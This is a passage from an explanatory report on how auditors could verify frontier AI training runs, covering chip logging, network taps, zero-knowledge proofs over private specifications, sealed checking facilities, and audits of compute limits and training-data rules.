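The third step matters because a trainer could otherwise hide the chips it used for a secret run. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of finding a chip from such a run within 30 days of its end:

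| Computation limit (operations) | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

In the middle row, 314 H100s at full speed could perform 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, a random inspection has a 0.31% chance of picking one of the 314. Each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of them would have logged at least one in the past month. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.3% chance of finding a snapshot from one of these chips, and 771 inspections would all fail to find one only about 10% of the time.

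Larger runs are easier to find because they use more chips. The calculation covers runs that use at least twice the permitted computation, since a snapshot taken before the run passes the limit does not show a violation. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could do the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

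The chip logs would work well with the newer designs. Shavit had no proven way to check that a transcript was genuine and left this as an open problem. A trainer that publishes a Merkle root of its weights at every step could show that a chip's snapshot matches the weights recorded for a particular step. Because the chip and the trainer would hash the weights differently, the trainer would also have to prove that both hashes are of the same weights.

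The plan has other weaknesses. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Scientists use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for firmware to distinguish this from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the auditor could vouch only for the chips that the owner agreed to have monitored. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can also defeat its protections, so inspectors would look for physical damage.

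Peigné and colleagues object more generally to evidence that depends on special chips, because only a few companies make them and rival states may not trust any of these companies. They also expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years to develop and install. Shavit's logging could start sooner on chips that already have the right security features, but the auditor would still have to trust the manufacturer's firmware.

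### Observing the traffic between machines

Peigné and colleagues' design gets its outside evidence from the network instead. A device on the network hashes the layer outputs, weights and gradients that the machines send each other. When the auditor samples a number that one machine sent to another, the trainer must prove that the same number appears in both its own record and the traffic.

In the earlier example with two machines, the first machine had weights (3, −1) and (1, −2), received the input (1, 2), and sent the message (1, 0). Suppose the trainer was secretly running a different model, whose first pair of weights was (4, −1). The machine would then have sent (2, 0). The trainer could still publish a consistent record with the declared weights and the message (1, 0), and every check on the arithmetic would pass. But the device on the network would have hashed (2, 0), so the record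 would not match the traffic.

The stronger of the two versions of this device is a physical tap that the auditor owns and installs. It copies the signals on a cable without interfering with them, removes details that vary between identical runs, and puts the rest into a Merkle tree. The auditor has to trust that they installed the right device and that nobody has tampered with it.

The weaker version uses the trainer's own programmable network cards. Each card has a built-in identity key and checks at startup that it is running approved firmware. It then sends its hashes through a channel that lets the auditor confirm which card and firmware produced them. Many clusters already have such cards, so early users could start with them. But the auditor must trust the card's maker, and an attacker who can alter the firmware or the supply chain could falsify the hashes. Peigné and colleagues therefore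 want every cluster to use physical taps eventually.

Taps themselves are not new. According to MIRI's system overview, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and record its network traffic. The harder task is to hash everything at full speed on hardware that rival parties can inspect. A link of 400 gigabits per second, the minimum speed in the 2026 design, can carry 50 GB each second. The paper gives these speeds for SHA-256:

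| Device | Speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA BlueField-3 network card | About 10 |
| Marvell OCTEON 10 | 12–25 |
| NVIDIA BlueField-4 (expected) | About 40 |
| Programmable chip in a physical tap (design target) | More than 100 |

Only the last of these could keep up with a full link, and nobody has yet built an open, formally verified tap that does so. A server with eight H100s often has eight such links, so a cluster of 2,048 servers could need more than 16,000 tapped connections. The estimate that verification adds 2 to 10% to the cost of training excludes this hardware.

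A tap also records only the bytes that cross a cable, so it can't show that the machines had just calculated them. A trainer could compute a permitted run in advance and resend its messages later while the chips did other work. But if that work needed several machines, they would have to exchange messages too, and the tap would record the extra traffic.

### Why traffic is hard to match to tensors

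To find a sampled number in the traffic, the trainer and the auditor need to know exactly which bytes should contain it. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, does not provide a stable rule for this, because the order of the bytes depends on settings such as the buffer size, the number of threads and the method for combining results. Network packets also contain sequence numbers and checksums that can change between runs, so the tap has to remove them before hashing.

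Some of the numbers in the trainer's record never cross the network. Suppose three machines have calculated gradients of 2, 5 and 4 for the same weight and need the sum. In one common method, the first machine sends 2 to the second, which adds 5 and sends 7 to the third. The third adds 4 and sends the total, 11, back to the others. A tap captures 2, 7 and 11, but not 5 or 4. To check the second machine's gradient, the proof has to show that 2 + 5 = 7 in the declared order of addition and that this 7 appears in the traffic.

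Peigné and colleagues suggest three solutions. Developers could maintain a modified version of NCCL with a documented byte layout, which they would have to update whenever NVIDIA changes the original. They could add a small program between NCCL and the network card that sends the tap a copy of each message in a standard format, which would add some memory traffic. Or NVIDIA could add a verifiable mode itself. All three would give the same assurance, so the choice depends mainly on who will do the maintenance and whether NVIDIA cooperates.

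The copying program would need particular care because it runs on the trainer's machines. If it could give the tap one message and send another to the next machine, the tap would no longer provide independent evidence of what was sent. The auditor would have to verify the program's signature and confirm that it controls what the machine sends.

The auditor also needs to know which connection carries which message. The trainer's software sets up this mapping when the run starts, so a false list of connections could direct the auditor to the wrong traffic. One proposed safeguard is for the tap to publish its own list and for the auditor to reject the run if the two lists differ. Peigné and colleagues consider the whole matching problem one of the three most critical tasks in their plan.

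### Who holds the tap's key

An auditor with a plain hash of the traffic could test guesses about the trainer's model and data, just as an outsider could with a plain hash of the learning rate. In the formal version of the design, the tap therefore combines the traffic with a secret key:

hₜ = F(K, trafficₜ)

Here F is a keyed hash function, K is the key for the run, and hₜ is the tag for step t. The auditor cannot test its guesses without K.

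The tap and the trainer's side hold the key, and the auditor never sees it. This protects the trainer, but anyone with the key can make a valid tag for invented traffic. That would not matter in the paper's worked example, where the auditor reads the hashes directly from the tap. In the formal protocol, however, the trainer passes on the tags together with its own commitments, so a trainer that knew the key could replace the real tags with tags for a computation that never took place.

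The tap could prevent this by signing each tag with a second key that the trainer does not have, but the paper does not specify such a signature. It assumes that the tap works correctly and does not collude with the trainer, and it lists a compromised tap and collusion as risks its security analysis does not cover. Moving the key into a protected area of a processor would make it harder to steal, but both sides would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

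The design in MIRI's system overview requires less trust between the parties. An optical splitter gives the trainer a copy of everything the tap sends to the auditor. The trainer stores the original traffic, calculates the same hashes, and checks that the tap has sent nothing else. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Ideally, several simple processors from different suppliers would calculate each hash, so that one compromised processor could not falsify the result unnoticed.

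### The blind spot inside each machine

Neither version of the network device in the 2026 design can observe traffic that stays inside a machine. The GPUs in a server exchange data through NVIDIA's NVLink connections, which never reach the outside network. When a trainer uses tensor parallelism within a server, the auditor has only the trainer's own record of the messages between those GPUs.

Hidden work could also fit inside a single server. At the full speed Shavit assumed for an H100, a server with eight of them could perform about 7 × 10²² operations in 100 days. That is roughly 0.2% of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so a trainer could not hide a frontier pre-training run this way but could secretly fine-tune an existing model. The amount of work that could be hidden has also grown, because NVIDIA now sells systems in which 72 GPUs share NVLink connections. Such a system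 could perform nine times as many operations even at the speed of an H100, and newer chips are faster.

A protected program on each GPU could hash the internal traffic, but Peigné and colleagues report that NVIDIA's current security technology lacks both the interface and the speed this would need. Shavit's snapshots would also capture data from inside the machine, because the chip takes them from its own memory, but they would be days apart.

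MIRI's system overview suggests testing whether a machine has room for hidden work. The auditor fills the machine's memory with random data and then asks for random pieces of it under a strict time limit. If the machine had kept something else in memory, it would have to fetch the missing data from elsewhere. Reading from local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, compared with one or two microseconds for another machine's memory, so the delay could reveal that the data was not stored locally. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, during which they could not do other work. The overview's author, Cankaya, knows of no demonstration that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

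### Taps at the edge of the cluster

Taps are also the main source of evidence in MIRI's system overview, which normally places them on the link between a group of machines and the outside world rather than between the machines themselves. This link carries much less data, and its contents are easier to interpret. For example, when a company runs a finished model for customers, the link carries the customers' questions and the model's answers, while the internal network carries tensors that mean little on their own.

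For this kind of work, a group can be as small as a few hundred chips. Training is harder to monitor because the machines depend on each other at every step. The overview gives two options: treat the whole training cluster as one group, or tap the internal network with devices that can handle its enormous traffic, probably by recording only random samples.

With the first option, the tap would capture training data entering and checkpoints leaving, but none of the steps in between. The auditor would have to rely on the trainer's record for those steps and check it by rerunning some of them. With the second option, the auditor would face the same problems as in the design of Peigné and colleagues. Engineers also have yet to show that passive splitters work reliably on the fastest links.

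A tap at the edge is better suited to catching a second, undeclared run. The overview's goal is a system in which the trainer can explain practically all outgoing traffic by recomputing it from the inputs. A trainer that secretly trained a model inside the cluster would still need to get it out. If the trainer sent the weights through the link, the auditor could find traffic that the declared work did not explain.

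The trainer might try to bypass the link by sending data over radio signals or the power cables. The overview considers it realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending the 810 GB of weights in a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 years. An employee could move them much faster on a storage drive, so the plan also depends on guards, cameras and inspections.

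The system is still a working draft, and its author asks readers to find mistakes in it. Several parts exist only as ideas or prototypes. Nobody has built the planned fixed-circuit version of the device that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Sampled evidence would be examined in a secure facility at the trainer's site.

### Training somewhere else

A complete record of one cluster cannot show what happened in another. The auditor may not see all of even a single run, because developers increasingly spread training over several data centres. Peigné and colleagues assume that the auditor can observe every link between machines, and they have not worked out how to combine evidence when different organisations control different parts of the network.

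*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a way for an auditor to check a developer's claim that its other data centres only answer customers' questions, without examining all the work in detail. It argues that inference, the use of finished models, naturally has a property it calls compartmentalisation, meaning that the work can stay in separate compartments, and that frontier training necessarily lacks this property. The paper introduces protocols for testing whether a data centre's work has the property and argues that no data centre could pass them while also carrying out a frontier training run. The developer could continue to serve its customers and would not have to reveal confidential information.

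The argument is plausible because training a large model across groups of machines requires far more communication between them than answering questions does. If an auditor divided a data centre into groups of machines and limited each group's outside connection to one gigabit per second, each group could still send about 30 million tokens of plain text per second, which is enough to answer questions. But if the groups were jointly training a model with 405 billion weights, sending one full set of gradients at two bytes each would take 1.8 hours, and doing so for 100,000 steps would take more than 20 years.

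However, some methods let groups of machines train separately and combine their results only once every few hundred steps. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same connection would need only 15 days, and compressing the updates could reduce this further, so a simple speed limit like the one in this example would not be enough. The paper claims that its protocols also work against training algorithms designed to evade them. The proposal's strength depends on whether that claim holds as such methods improve.

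The auditor must also know where to run the test, because a developer could pass at every data centre it has declared while training in an undeclared one. Shavit's register could help to find undeclared data centres by showing that chips are missing, but manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips when he proposed it, and governments may never locate some of them.

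## Keeping the architecture private

A zero-knowledge proof can hide a model's weights and data from an auditor. Hiding the architecture is harder, because the auditor has to know what is being proved, and in most systems that requires a full description of the model.

Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that companies keep such descriptions secret because they fear that competitors will copy the ideas behind their advantage. A rival that learned how to build better models could use that knowledge in everything it trained afterwards, whereas stealing a model's weights would give it only that model. The training specification would show a rival the trainer's methods as well as the model's layers. Harack adds that states worry about other states finding weaknesses in their industrial or military systems.

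Some developers publish their architectures anyway. Meta released the dimensions of Llama 3.1, so Peigné and colleagues could use it for their cost estimates. But Peigné and colleagues also want their method to work for developers who keep their architectures private. They note that Baker and colleagues, who estimated the cost of proving a whole training run, reported that such proofs would reveal the architecture.

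### Why most proofs give the architecture away

The trainer and the auditor must agree on which function a proof covers, as Anchuri and colleagues note. In most systems, they do this by sharing the list of constraints, which cryptographers call the circuit. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. Its constraint is:

output = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

The proof hides all five values, but the auditor's software needs the equation to check the proof. The equation contains two products, so the auditor learns that the layer has two inputs. For a whole model, the circuit reveals the width of every layer and the order of the operations, which is in effect the architecture.

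Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system with this limitation, called ZkAudit. It works in two stages:

1. The trainer publishes a commitment to each training example and takes the order of training from a public source of random numbers. It trains the model, then publishes proofs of the training steps and a commitment to the final weights.
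2. A user sends the trainer a question in the form of a function of the data and weights, such as whether the data include a certain copyrighted work. The trainer publishes the answer and a proof that it follows from the committed data and weights.

The user never receives the data or the weights but does need the architecture. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call this one of the system's two major limitations; the other is that it does not protect against poisoned data. Revealing the architecture did little harm in their tests, which used MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a published design, and a small recommender system based on a published Facebook model. Proving a training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. An audit cost as little as $10 for the recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

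### One checking program for every model

Peigné and colleagues avoid the problem by using the same public checking program for every model and giving it the specification as a secret input.

Suppose one trainer's specification says "multiply, ReLU, multiply" and another's says "multiply, multiply". In ZkAudit, the two models would have different circuits. In this scheme, both trainers run the same program, which confirms the hash, reads the first operation, applies the matching check and moves on to the next. In both cases, the auditor verifies that the trainer has a specification with the published hash and that the sampled values follow from it. According to the paper, one program could serve both a prototype with 10 million weights and a model with a trillion.

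In the paper's formal section, a public compiler instead turns each specification into its own checking program. The trainer would have to keep that program secret, because it would contain the architecture. But a secret program that approved everything would also produce valid proofs, so the trainer would need to prove that its program came from the compiler. The trainer does not need this extra proof with the single public program.

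The table, based on one in the paper, shows what each party handles.

| | Trainer | Checking program | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training specification | All of it | All of it, as a secret input | Only its hash |
| Weights | All of them | Those needed for the check | None |
| Layer outputs and gradients | All of them | Those needed for the check | None |
| Merkle roots of the run | Computes and publishes them | Checks secret values against them | Reads them in the public record |
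| Merkle roots from the network tap | No role | Checks messages against them | Reads them from the tap |
| Proof | Sends it to the auditor | Produces it, through the zkVM | Verifies it |

The checking program runs on the trainer's machines, so the trainer can give it secrets without disclosing them. However, Peigné and colleagues claim zero knowledge only for proofs that the trainer produces one after another in a single audit. A trainer that answered several regulators at once would need a stronger guarantee.

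### What still leaks

By the paper's own account, the auditor still learns:

- the number of layers, from the length of the chain of hashes
- the approximate size of the model, from the trainer's storage or its regulatory filings
- the number of steps, the training schedule and any other public settings
- the sizes of the proofs
- the positions that the auditor sampled, and whether the trainer passed

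The trainer publishes six roots per layer at every step, which reveals the number of layers. An outsider who counts 756 roots in a step can work out that the model has 126 layers. The formal version of the protocol combines the roots for each step into one, which would hide the number of layers.

Peigné and colleagues argue that trainers already disclose a model's number of layers and approximate size under the regulations the method is meant to support. But trainers can give a regulator these figures in confidence, whereas a public record would reveal them to anyone.

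Network traffic could also reveal the model's width, a leak the paper does not discuss. If the trainer divides the layers among several machines, the machines send each other layer outputs. A message of 67,108,864 bytes for 2,048 tokens, at two bytes per number, contains 16,384 numbers per token, which is the width of Llama 3.1 405B. The tap could withhold message sizes from the auditor, but Peigné and colleagues want to use traffic volume to catch models with more layers than declared.

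The hash of the specification, the running count of operations and the auditor's requests for particular tensors could also reveal more about the architecture than the paper lists.

### Testing guesses against the hash

Peigné and colleagues use a secret key for the tap's hashes but not for the specification's hash, so anyone can test guesses about the specification against its hash.

The specification does contain random seeds, which might make guessing impractical, but the paper does not specify their length. Suppose a rival has narrowed the specification down to a million candidates, each complete except for a 32-bit seed, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. The schema puts the seeds at the end, so the rival could hash the rest of each candidate once and recompute only the last part for each seed. At a billion hashes per second per GPU, 1,000 GPUs could test every combination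 in about 72 minutes. If the seed were a random 128-bit number, the same GPUs would need about 10¹⁹ years to test every seed for a single candidate.

Few rivals could produce a list that included the exact specification, down to the version numbers of the GPU routines. The hash would be more useful to someone checking whether a leaked document was genuine.

A long seed protects the specification only while it stays secret. If the auditor supplied part of the seed, as an earlier section suggested, it would know that part. Mixing a separate 256-bit random number into the hash, as in any hiding commitment, would be safer. This would add very little computation to a proof, and two runs with the same specification would have different hashes.

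### Working out the size from a running count

To enforce a limit on computing, Peigné and colleagues include a public running total of operations in each step's proof. Subtracting one total from the next gives the number of operations per step. For a dense model, this is roughly:

operations per step ≈ 6 × weights × tokens per batch

Suppose the total rises by 1.02 × 10¹⁹ in one step and the batch contains 4.19 million tokens. The model then has about 1.02 × 10¹⁹ / (6 × 4.19 × 10⁶) weights, or 405 billion. If the count includes attention, which this formula leaves out, the estimate will be a few per cent too high. If the batch size is secret, an outsider can try likely values. Assuming a batch twice as large, for example, gives about 203 billion weights.

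The size and the number of layers together give the width, because each layer in many language models has about 12 × width² weights. A model with 405 billion weights and 126 layers would have a width of about 16,370, close to the true figure of 16,384.

The trainer could avoid this leak by keeping the total secret. At each step, it would publish a hiding commitment to the new total and prove that the new total equals the old total plus the operations in the step and is still below the limit. If the specification never changes, the trainer would only need to prove once, before the run, that the operations per step multiplied by the number of steps is below the limit. The trainer should also declare a round number as its limit. If the limit were just above the true total, an outsider could divide it by the number of steps to closely estimate the operations per step.

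### Asking for a particular tensor

As the paper describes a check, the auditor names a tensor, such as the output of layer 40 or a gradient on a certain machine, and picks random entries in it. To request valid entries from layer 40's output, the auditor must know that the layer exists and how large its output is.

The sampled positions also reveal the matrix dimensions. If the auditor draws 4,605 random column numbers from a matrix with 16,384 columns, the highest will usually be within ten of 16,384. Widths tend to be round numbers, so anyone who saw the list could work out the exact width.

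The checking program could instead choose the positions itself, using the audit seed and the secret specification. For example, the seed might produce the fraction 0.37, which the program would convert to layer 47 of 126. The proof would confirm that the program had sampled correctly without revealing the layer. The program would also have to keep the layer's roots secret by checking them against one combined root for the step. However, an auditor who suspected a particular layer could no longer ask about it.

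### New kinds of layer

Even if all these leaks occurred, an outsider would learn the model's dimensions but not its optimiser, its activation functions or how the trainer divides work among chips.

A new kind of layer would be harder to hide, because someone would have to extend the public checking program to support it, and that would reveal it. The design protects a secret combination of known operations better than it protects a new operation, though a new operation is probably what a developer would most want to hide.

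A trainer could describe its invention privately as a series of basic instructions, if the checking program accepted them, but this would be slow. The paper estimates that a multiplication and addition takes about 1,000 processor cycles with the zkVM's general-purpose instructions, compared with about 90 constraints in a dedicated circuit.

### An auditor who cannot read the rules

Secrecy also makes the audit less useful, because an auditor who cannot read the specification can establish that the run followed it but cannot judge whether the specified training was acceptable.

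In the one-weight model from the first section, the loss was the average of (prediction − answer)². A dishonest trainer could commit to (prediction − answer − 1)² instead, which trains the model to overshoot every answer by 1. Starting from a weight of 2, correctly calculating one step with this loss gives 2.6, whereas the normal loss gives 2.3. The 2.6 would pass every check because it follows from the committed specification. A real trainer could use the same approach to reward a hidden behaviour or leave out examples that a regulator had required.

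The trainer can partly solve this by proving selected facts about the hidden specification. ZkAudit already lets users query hidden data and weights, and the checking program could allow the same for the specification. For example, it could confirm that the loss function is the standard one for predicting the next token, or that the software draws every example with equal probability. Peigné and colleagues propose that trainers commit to such claims before the run, including limits on compute, the absence of a reinforcement-learning phase and a maximum share of data that a public classifier may flag. The trainer could publish these claims at the start or reveal them one at a time.

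An auditor could also ask new questions after the run, because the hash still fixes the specification. This would help if researchers discovered a dangerous technique that nobody had thought to ask about.

### Who chooses the questions

Each answer reveals some information. If a model's width is a multiple of 128 and no more than 32,768, there are 256 possible widths, and eight yes-or-no questions that each halve the range are enough to find the right one. An auditor free to ask anything could reconstruct most of the specification this way, so the two sides need to agree on a list of questions or a limit on their number.

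Peigné and colleagues have the trainer publish the claims but do not say who decides which claims it must make. A trainer that chose its own would leave out anything embarrassing. A regulator that wrote the list would have to anticipate ways around each claim without having read any specifications. For example, a trainer could truthfully claim that its run had no reinforcement-learning phase but train on answers that another model wrote and a reward function selected. The specification would describe ordinary training, although the effect might be similar to that of reinforcement learning.

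Harack notes that the auditor may also need to keep its tests secret. A test of whether a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a trainer who has seen the test could prepare the model to pass it. With the zero-knowledge approach, the trainer runs the test itself, so it must see the test. The auditor can at least wait to send the test until the trainer has committed to its model.

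### Checking the run in a sealed room

MIRI's system overview prefers to rerun the computation in a sealed facility, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature. The facility would stand inside the trainer's own data centre and contain at least three separate sets of computers: one that the trainer trusts, one that the auditor trusts and one that a third party trusts. A check would work as follows:

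1. The auditor sends a challenge through a one-way optical link.
2. The trainer provides the requested material in readable form, and optical splitters copy it to all three sets of computers.
3. Each set checks the material against the earlier hashes, reruns the computation and looks for violations.
4. The computers compare their answers, and the result leaves the room only if they agree.

The auditor and the trainer both receive a copy of the result, which can be as short as the hashes the auditor asked about. The auditor's computer handles the whole architecture but should not be able to send it out in such a short result.

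Each side needs only a small, simple computer that it fully trusts. That computer can pass heavy calculations to ordinary AI chips without giving them the result the trainer claimed, so a compromised chip cannot just return the expected answer.

Rerunning a step would take far less computing than proving it. A training step for Llama 3.1 405B on 4.2 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ operations. A rack of 72 GPUs that each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about six minutes, so it could check 1,000 steps in about four days. Proving the same steps would cost between $14 million and $870 million, by the estimates in an earlier section. However, the rack would have to reproduce the trainer's rounding exactly, and the trainer would have to load about 4 TB of weights and optimiser state for each step.

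The secrecy depends on the walls, the guards and the filters on the outgoing link. The auditor's device could hide a message in the timing or colour of its light signals. To prevent this, the trainer's equipment would convert the light to an electrical signal and back, and send it on at a random time. A device could also give a wrong answer on purpose to block a result, which would leak one bit. The overview proposes a limit on such failures and warns that even a few bits could matter. Eight bits would be enough to reveal the width in the example above.

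In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose combining a similar facility, which both sides would verify, with simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres. They believe the whole system could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. In the version Harack describes, the facility is a neutral data centre under joint supervision. The trainer would have to send its secrets there, whereas under MIRI's plan they never leave the trainer's site.

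### Relying on a chip, a program or a person

**Trusted execution hardware.** Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read, and then sign a statement identifying the program. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips support this feature, known as confidential computing. Harack considers it good enough for commercial models but doubts that it could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. MIRI argues in its overview that rival states cannot establish that a complex chip is free of sabotage. Researchers have altered a chip's behaviour by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

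With **mutually inspected code**, both sides can read a test program before it runs on secret data and agree on what it may output. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic demonstrated this with private data from more than one organisation. He believes companies and regulators could use it at scale today. It suits questions about a hidden specification, since the trainer can see in advance what each answer will disclose. But inspection shows only what the code should do, so both sides still need to know that the computer ran that code and kept the data secret. The demonstration left this to hardware such as confidential computing.

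**A third-party auditor.** A trainer could instead show its specification to an outside expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The expert could notice problems that a fixed set of questions would miss. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues consider such audits rarely practical, because the auditor needs specialised knowledge and strong security, and there is often no candidate whom both sides trust. Harack adds that people remember what they see, whereas a program can discard everything except its result.

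Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also considered multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without revealing their data. They estimate that using it to train an image network with only eight layers, while protecting against a dishonest party, could require up to 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees.

| Method | Who or what handles the readable architecture | What the trainer must trust | What the regulator must trust |
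|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the trainer's machines | The secrecy of the proof system | The public checking program and the proof system |
| Sealed facility | Computers belonging to all sides | Physical security and filters on the outgoing link | Its own computer in the facility |
| Trusted execution hardware | A protected area of a chip | The chip's manufacturer | The chip's manufacturer |
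| Mutually inspected code | The computer that runs the code | Its own reading of the code, and the hardware | Its own reading of the code, and the hardware |
| Third-party auditor | A person or firm | The auditor's discretion and security | The auditor's skill and independence |

A regulator could combine some of these methods. An expert whom both sides accept could read the specification once, inside a sealed room, and confirm that its hash matches the published one. Zero-knowledge proofs could then show that the run followed the approved specification, without anyone else reading it. The expert would have to return whenever the trainer amended the specification.

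## Which rules such an audit could enforce

Proof that a run followed a private specification is of little use to a regulator unless the specification complies with a public rule. Peigné and colleagues therefore let the trainer add public promises to its first commitment, and later proofs must show that each promise was kept. The first rule they target is a limit on computing.

### How a limit becomes a check

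The trainer writes its promises in a file, and the file's hash becomes the fourth part of h_commit. The file can set a maximum number of operations and steps, name the type of training, and identify the program that filters the data.

Each proof of a training step then carries the running total mentioned earlier:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t

The trainer can produce a valid proof only if the new total is within the limit. If the limit is 1,000 operations and each step takes 240, the totals after the first four steps are 240, 480, 720 and 960. A fifth step would bring the total to 1,200, so the trainer could not produce a valid proof for it. Updating the total and comparing it with the limit takes fewer than 100 constraints, while a full step takes trillions.

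Training a model like Llama 3.1 405B takes 1.02 × 10¹⁹ operations per step, as given earlier, so the total would pass the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 980,000 steps.

The same method works for steps and tokens. The paper also lists GPU-hours, but a specification does not determine how long the chips take, so a limit on GPU-hours would need other evidence.

The running total guarantees that every step stayed within the limit only if the trainer proves every step. The paper claims this guarantee, but the proposed budget covers proofs of only ten full steps. A proof of step 50,000 uses the total after step 49,999 without checking it, so the trainer could have entered a false one. If the specification never changes, the single pre-run proof described earlier solves this problem.

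A rule also has to state what counts as an operation. To save memory, many developers discard layer outputs during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds about a third to the work. A run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations excluding this recomputation comes to about 1.07 × 10²⁵ including it, so whether the rule counts recomputation could decide whether the run crosses the European threshold.

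### Using more computing than declared

The running total counts declared operations, so a trainer could appear to stay below a threshold by declaring a smaller run than it carries out. Peigné and colleagues describe how an auditor would detect this.

| What the trainer hides | What changes | Which check notices |
|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | The weights sit at different positions in the Merkle tree | Opening one starting weight |
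| More layers | The last declared layer does not lead to the recorded loss or gradients, and the machines exchange more data | One check of a step, or the volume of traffic |
| More data | Some training examples are missing from the committed dataset | Opening random inputs against the dataset root |
| More steps | The network tap counts more steps than the record contains | Comparing the two numbers |

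Suppose the trainer declares 100 layers and runs 126. The recorded loss depends on the output of layer 126, but the declared model would compute its loss from the output of layer 100. If the auditor asks for a proof of this part of the training step, the declared calculation will not produce the recorded loss.

For hidden data, let α be the total amount of data divided by the declared amount. A random training example then belongs to the committed dataset with probability 1/α. If the auditor checks Q random examples, the chance of finding at least one undeclared example is:

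P(detect) = 1 − α^(−Q)

A trainer that uses ten times the declared data passes each check with probability 1/10, so two checks detect it 99% of the time. A 99% detection rate requires seven checks if the trainer uses twice the declared data and 49 if it uses 10% more.

A trainer that replaces declared examples with undeclared ones breaks a rule about data but performs the same number of operations. If it instead went over the declared data several more times, every input would pass the data check, and the additional work would show up only in the step count.

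### The price, and what it assumes about the tap

Peigné and colleagues estimate that this audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000, of which the genesis proof makes up about $14,000. Ten checks of the input data would cost about $120 if each cost as much as checking a single operation, and comparing the step counts would cost almost nothing. They still use a larger budget by default because further analysis might reveal ways around the cheap checks.

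Ten input checks have a 99.9% chance of catching a trainer that doubles its data, but only about a 61% chance of catching one that adds 10%.

The checks work best against a trainer whose record mixes true and false information, such as a false width in the specification and the real weights in the Merkle tree. They would not expose a trainer that accurately records a small run and leaves out a larger one, which only the network traffic could reveal.

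The low overhead therefore depends on a network tap that covers every link for the whole run, and on a way to match the traffic it records to steps and tensors. Neither exists yet, and a tap cannot capture training that fits inside one machine.

Even a perfect tap could miss an increase in batch size. When machines average their gradients, they send one number per weight, however many examples each machine has processed. In a cluster that exchanges only weights and gradients, a trainer could therefore double the batch size, and so the computation, without changing the number or size of the messages. Each step would take about twice as long, but the trainer could blame slow chips. To verify the batch size, the auditor would have to recompute part of a gradient from the declared examples and compare it with the traffic. One such check should be enough if the trainer enlarged every batch. By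 the estimates in an earlier section, it would cost about $1,000, which the proposed budget does not include.

### A rule about the training data

A regulator might also require that no more than a certain share of the data contain some kind of material, such as instructions for making weapons. The trainer would commit to its dataset, the limit and a public classifier, which is a program that sorts documents into permitted and flagged. The audit would then go as follows:

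1. After the trainer has committed, the audit seed selects random documents.
2. The trainer opens each one inside a zero-knowledge proof and runs the classifier on it there.
3. The proof reveals how many documents the classifier flagged, but not what they contain.
4. The auditor works out how far the share in the whole dataset could lie above the share in the sample.

The last step uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random samples. For n documents, the chance that the sample share falls short of the true share by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). To keep this chance below δ, the auditor needs:

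n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point and an error chance of one in a million, the auditor must sample n = 13.8 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 69,000 documents, however large the dataset is. If the limit is 3% and the classifier flags 1,242 of the 69,000 documents, or 1.8%, the auditor can be almost certain that the true share is below 2.8%, and so within the limit.

A margin of one percentage point is too wide for rules about rare material. If the classifier flags none of the 69,000 documents, a more exact calculation shows that the true share is below 0.02%, with the same chance of error. But a dataset of 10 billion documents could still contain up to 2 million such documents.

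Peigné and colleagues do not give a price for this audit. The classifier does not have to reproduce a GPU's rounding, so the trainer could use an existing proof system for finished models, such as zkLLM, which can prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If that takes one GPU at $2 an hour, 69,000 documents would cost at most about $35,000, unless the documents are long.

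The sample also has to reflect how often the trainer uses each document. If flagged documents make up 1% of the dataset but the software draws them 20 times as often as the others, they make up about 17% of the training examples. The auditor could avoid this problem by sampling from the batches instead of the dataset.

The classifier's mistakes also limit what the rule can detect. Suppose it catches 90% of forbidden documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 1% of a clean dataset and about 1.4% of a dataset with 0.5% forbidden documents. With a margin of one percentage point, the auditor could not tell the two apart.

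A trainer can also test its documents against a public classifier in advance and rewrite any it flags, for example by translating them, encoding them, or splitting dangerous instructions among several harmless-looking pages. Peigné and colleagues call this semantic smuggling and expect rules against it to need far more checks than a limit on computing would. A classifier that processes one document at a time also cannot determine whether the trainer had the right to use a document, or what a model might learn from a million documents together.

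### The European Union's AI Act

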